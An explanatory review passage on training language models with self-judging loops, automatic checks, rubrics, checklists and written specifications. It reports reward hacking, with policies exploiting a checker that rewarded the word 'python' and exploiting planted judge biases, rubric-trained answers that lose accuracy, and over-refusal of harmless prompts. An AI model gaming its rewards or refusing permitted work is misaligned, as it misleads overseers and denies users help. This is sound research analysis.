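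A simplified case shows when this can work. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the judge consistently favours one of them. Every round of training makes the favoured answer more common, until the model gives it almost every time. The model's accuracy then equals the share of questions on which the judge favours the right answer. If that share is 80%, a model that starts at 60% can rise to 80%, and a model that starts at 85% will fall to 80%. The model therefore improves only while judging is more reliable than generating.

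Random errors do not lower this ceiling, as long as the judge picks the right answer more often than not on every question.

The Google experiment suggests that the condition can hold, since a policy improved with its own starting model as the judge. The condition is harder to meet in subjects such as mathematics, where the Tencent team's judge was little better than chance.

A judge that likes familiar text creates a further problem, because the most familiar text is what the model already writes. Suppose its reward for an answer is $c$ times the logarithm of that answer's probability. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

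$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

If $c$ equals β, the exponent is 2. An answer that the model gave nine times as often as another becomes 81 times as common after one round and 6,561 times as common after two. This happens whether the common answer is right or wrong. The model becomes more certain and its answers less varied, so its later pairs contain fewer real alternatives to learn from.

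According to *ABC-Align*, studies from 2024 found that models that train against their own outputs stop improving or get worse once the outputs lose variety or the models learn to exploit the scoring.

Training may also make the model a better judge, which would raise the limit on how much later rounds can improve it. The loop's own scores can't confirm that the judge has improved, because a judge that has drifted will give high scores to a policy that has drifted in the same way. Having people check 500 pairs after each round would measure the judge's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

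## Whether written rules, rubrics and automatic checks remove the dependence

Human and AI labellers introduce errors into preference datasets, so developers have looked for training signals that need no labeller. A program can check the answer, a judge can score it against a list of criteria, or a written specification can set out how the model should behave. Each method replaces some comparisons but depends on something else that a person or a model must supply.

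The following example shows how much each method leaves undecided. A user writes, "My friend's father died last week. What should I say to her? Please keep it under 100 words." The model drafts two messages, both under 100 words. Message A offers condolences, promises to bring dinner on Thursday and tells the friend to stay strong. Message B offers condolences and invites her to talk about her father whenever she likes, but offers no practical help.

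### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, puts a program in place of the reward model. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it runs a set of tests. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then measures each response against its group:

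$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses pass, each of the two gets a value of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes the correct responses more likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, so the coverage problem remains.

Automatic checks don't need preference judgments, but someone still has to write the answer key, the tests and the checking program. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks. Programs that compare responses with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Most often, these had been rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the key's.

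Tests of code mostly err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because they do not cover every way a program can fail. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Answer keys contain mistakes too. About 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person or a model still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly.

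### Checks that err at random and checks that a policy can exploit

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that a check accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. If these errors are random, the average reward for a correct response exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker's $J$ is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. When both rates equal ε, $J$ is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips weaken preference labels. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50.

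Random errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

Errors in an automatic check do far more damage when a policy can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker wrongly reward responses containing the word "python". The trained policy then solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. The distinction between label noise and label bias therefore also applies to automatic checks.

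A higher score after training with an automatic check does not prove that the check supplied the information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse. Researchers dispute the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

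### Preference pairs without a labeller

Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. In an example from Lambert, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that rule. Both poems go into the dataset as responses to the full request, with the one that follows the rule marked as chosen. For mathematics, a correct answer can be the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected.

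The policy still learns from a preference dataset, and only the source of the labels has changed. The label also covers only one property. Lambert thought the poem without the constraint was worse as a poem too, but a program that checks first letters could not have detected that.

A program can count the words in the message to the grieving friend, but messages A and B both pass that check, as would an empty message, so the word count doesn't show which is better.

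### Rubrics

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria, and a language model decides whether a response meets them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

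$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights $w_j$ by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose the rubric for the grieving friend has three criteria. Offering condolences is essential, offering practical help is important, and telling her how to feel is a pitfall. Message A meets the first two and scores 1.7 out of 2.6, or 0.65. Message B offers condolences and avoids the pitfall, so it scores 1.9 out of 2.6, or 0.73. If the rubric's writer decides that practical help is essential, A wins with 0.69 to B's 0.66. The writer's opinion about practical help therefore determines which message wins, even though nobody compared the two.

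Gunjal and colleagues studied how much the source of the rubric matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, because this had worked better than using fixed weights.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the response directly | 23.9% |
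| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone was about as useful as a rubric alone. An AI model could write a rubric as useful as a person's, but only when it had a good answer to start from. The test somewhat favoured rubrics, because HealthBench grades responses with physician-written rubrics. The comparison also did not include a reward model trained on preferences.

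### Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses against the same rubrics.

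Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In about a third of the rejected cases, the criterion required several things and the judge credited it when the response met only some of them. For example, a judge might accept "offers condolences and mentions her father" when the message only offers condolences.

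The stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check facts or forbid something carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is harder than listing what a good one should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem, so the explanation remains unproven. The panel also consists of AI models, which have their own biases, but a general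 bias towards long answers cannot explain the result, because the panel preferred the original model's answers even though the trained policy's were much longer.

The researchers found these gaps by asking for an overall preference without the rubric. A developer who trains only on rubrics would still need such preference judgements, from people or trusted models, to find what the rubrics had left out.

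### When judges disagree about the same rubric

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, keeping the rubrics fixed. Before training, the model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. After training, it scored between 0.296, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and 0.339, with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge changed the score by up to 0.043, which is more than the 0.039 the model gained from training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

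Training with some judges also produced very long answers. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 1,000 tokens in one test, up from 4% before training. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the examiner, which could have favoured the policy trained with it, but an examiner from another model family gave similar rankings.

Averaging two judges did not improve on the better one. Training with Gemini alone gave a score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, and the two averaged gave 0.307. The researchers then took the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most and removed their effect on training by giving each one its group's average reward. The score rose to 0.347.

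The best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, again without the disputed responses and with more weight on the more confident judge. If a judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 have variance $V$, its weight is $1/(1+V)$. For example, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1, while one that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Their combined score is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

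These gains may be less reliable than they look. On a 1,000-prompt subset, removing about 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. This uneven pattern suggests that the results partly reflect chance differences between training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

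Removing disputed responses also leaves the dispute unresolved. If one judge thinks "stay strong" tells the friend how to feel and another thinks it is ordinary kindness, message A may drop out of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the method could discard cases in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

Judges can also share a weakness that policies learn to exploit during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

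### Checklists against preference-trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares checklists with reward models trained on preferences. For each of 130,000 user requests, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-72B responses of varying quality and had it write a checklist based on the ways they failed. The same model then scored pairs of responses on every item, with help from a program when an item could be checked exactly. The researchers used the higher-scoring response as the chosen one in a preference pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO.

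For comparison, they picked the preferred responses with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The next table gives results on two tests of how well models follow detailed instructions. IFEval checks answers with programs, and its loose version ignores minor formatting differences.

| How the chosen response was picked | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
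|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

The checklists did best in every column, although they hardly changed the strict IFEval score and beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench. The title's general claim is too strong, however, because the Skywork reward model won by a large margin on AlpacaEval's conversational prompts. This would be expected if checklists capture the requirements a request states and preference data capture qualities that users rarely spell out.

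The method also still trains on a preference dataset, but the checklist and the judge replace the reward model. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To stop this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and match the request's tone. They had to supply this general preference because the separate checklists had missed it.

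### Written principles and specifications

Written principles are meant to state general preferences once, for every prompt. In Constitutional AI, an AI judge used such principles to choose between responses. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model the text of safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that deliberative alignment, like several other rule-based methods, still relies on a language model to decide whether a response satisfies a rule.

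They tried to limit the model's role to answering simple questions. Llama-3.3-70B recorded the topic of each prompt and whether the user asked for a method or for step-by-step instructions. It also recorded whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained useful information. Eight hand-written rules turned these records into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
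2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

If two responses got different verdicts, the higher-ranked one became the chosen response in a preference pair. Anyone can trace this label to the records and rules that produced it, and a logic solver confirmed that no two rules could give conflicting verdicts. Consistent rules can still produce bad labels if the records are wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the records for 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. The model wrongly recorded a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of the 182 prompts where a comparison was possible.

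Under these rules, messages A and B both count as helpful compliance on a harmless topic, so they tie and produce no preference pair. Suppose the user adds that the friend has talked about ending her life, and the model records the topic as self-harm. If the model also classifies "What should I say to her?" as a request for a method, the rules count any useful advice as harmful compliance and rank a refusal above it. If it doesn't, no rule covers useful advice and the pair gets no label. The same rules therefore give different results depending on how the model classifies the question.

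Lyu and Rahmani also gave the same Llama model the rules in ordinary language and asked it for verdicts directly. Its preference was the opposite of the rule-based label on 93 of 443 pairs. A policy trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, while a policy trained on the direct verdicts refused 45.6%. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The experiment shows that one model can apply the same rules in two ways and get different preferences. It does not show which approach is better, because the pairs were selected partly with the rule-based method and nobody checked which labels were right.

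Judges can agree more often when an expert has supplied the answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built preference pairs from 100 expert-written legal questions with reference answers. A judge recorded whether each response attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the supplied documents, was correct and was complete. When the documents contained the answer, the label depended on the first of these criteria on which the two responses differed. When the researchers repeated the labelling with other judges, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed.

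The order of the qualities is still a choice. Under this order, a response that is fully supported by the documents but reaches the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct response that is only partly supported. This makes sense for training a model to rely on its documents, but a client who wants the right answer might prefer the reverse.

A specification could settle the case of the grieving friend in favor of message B by prohibiting the model from telling people how to feel. But whoever wrote the specification would have made that choice, and some people find "stay strong" comforting. Better judges and clearer rules cannot establish how many people do, or whether this friend is one of them, so someone has to ask them or observe what they choose.

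### Using the methods together

Developers can use these methods alongside preference data. Tülu 3, the open project that introduced the term RLVR, trained on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o as well as on automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which automatic checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, worked better than either kind of reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

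Published recipes such as Tülu 3's show how the methods fit together, but they are a poor guide to the leading commercial models. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels used for those models is unknown.
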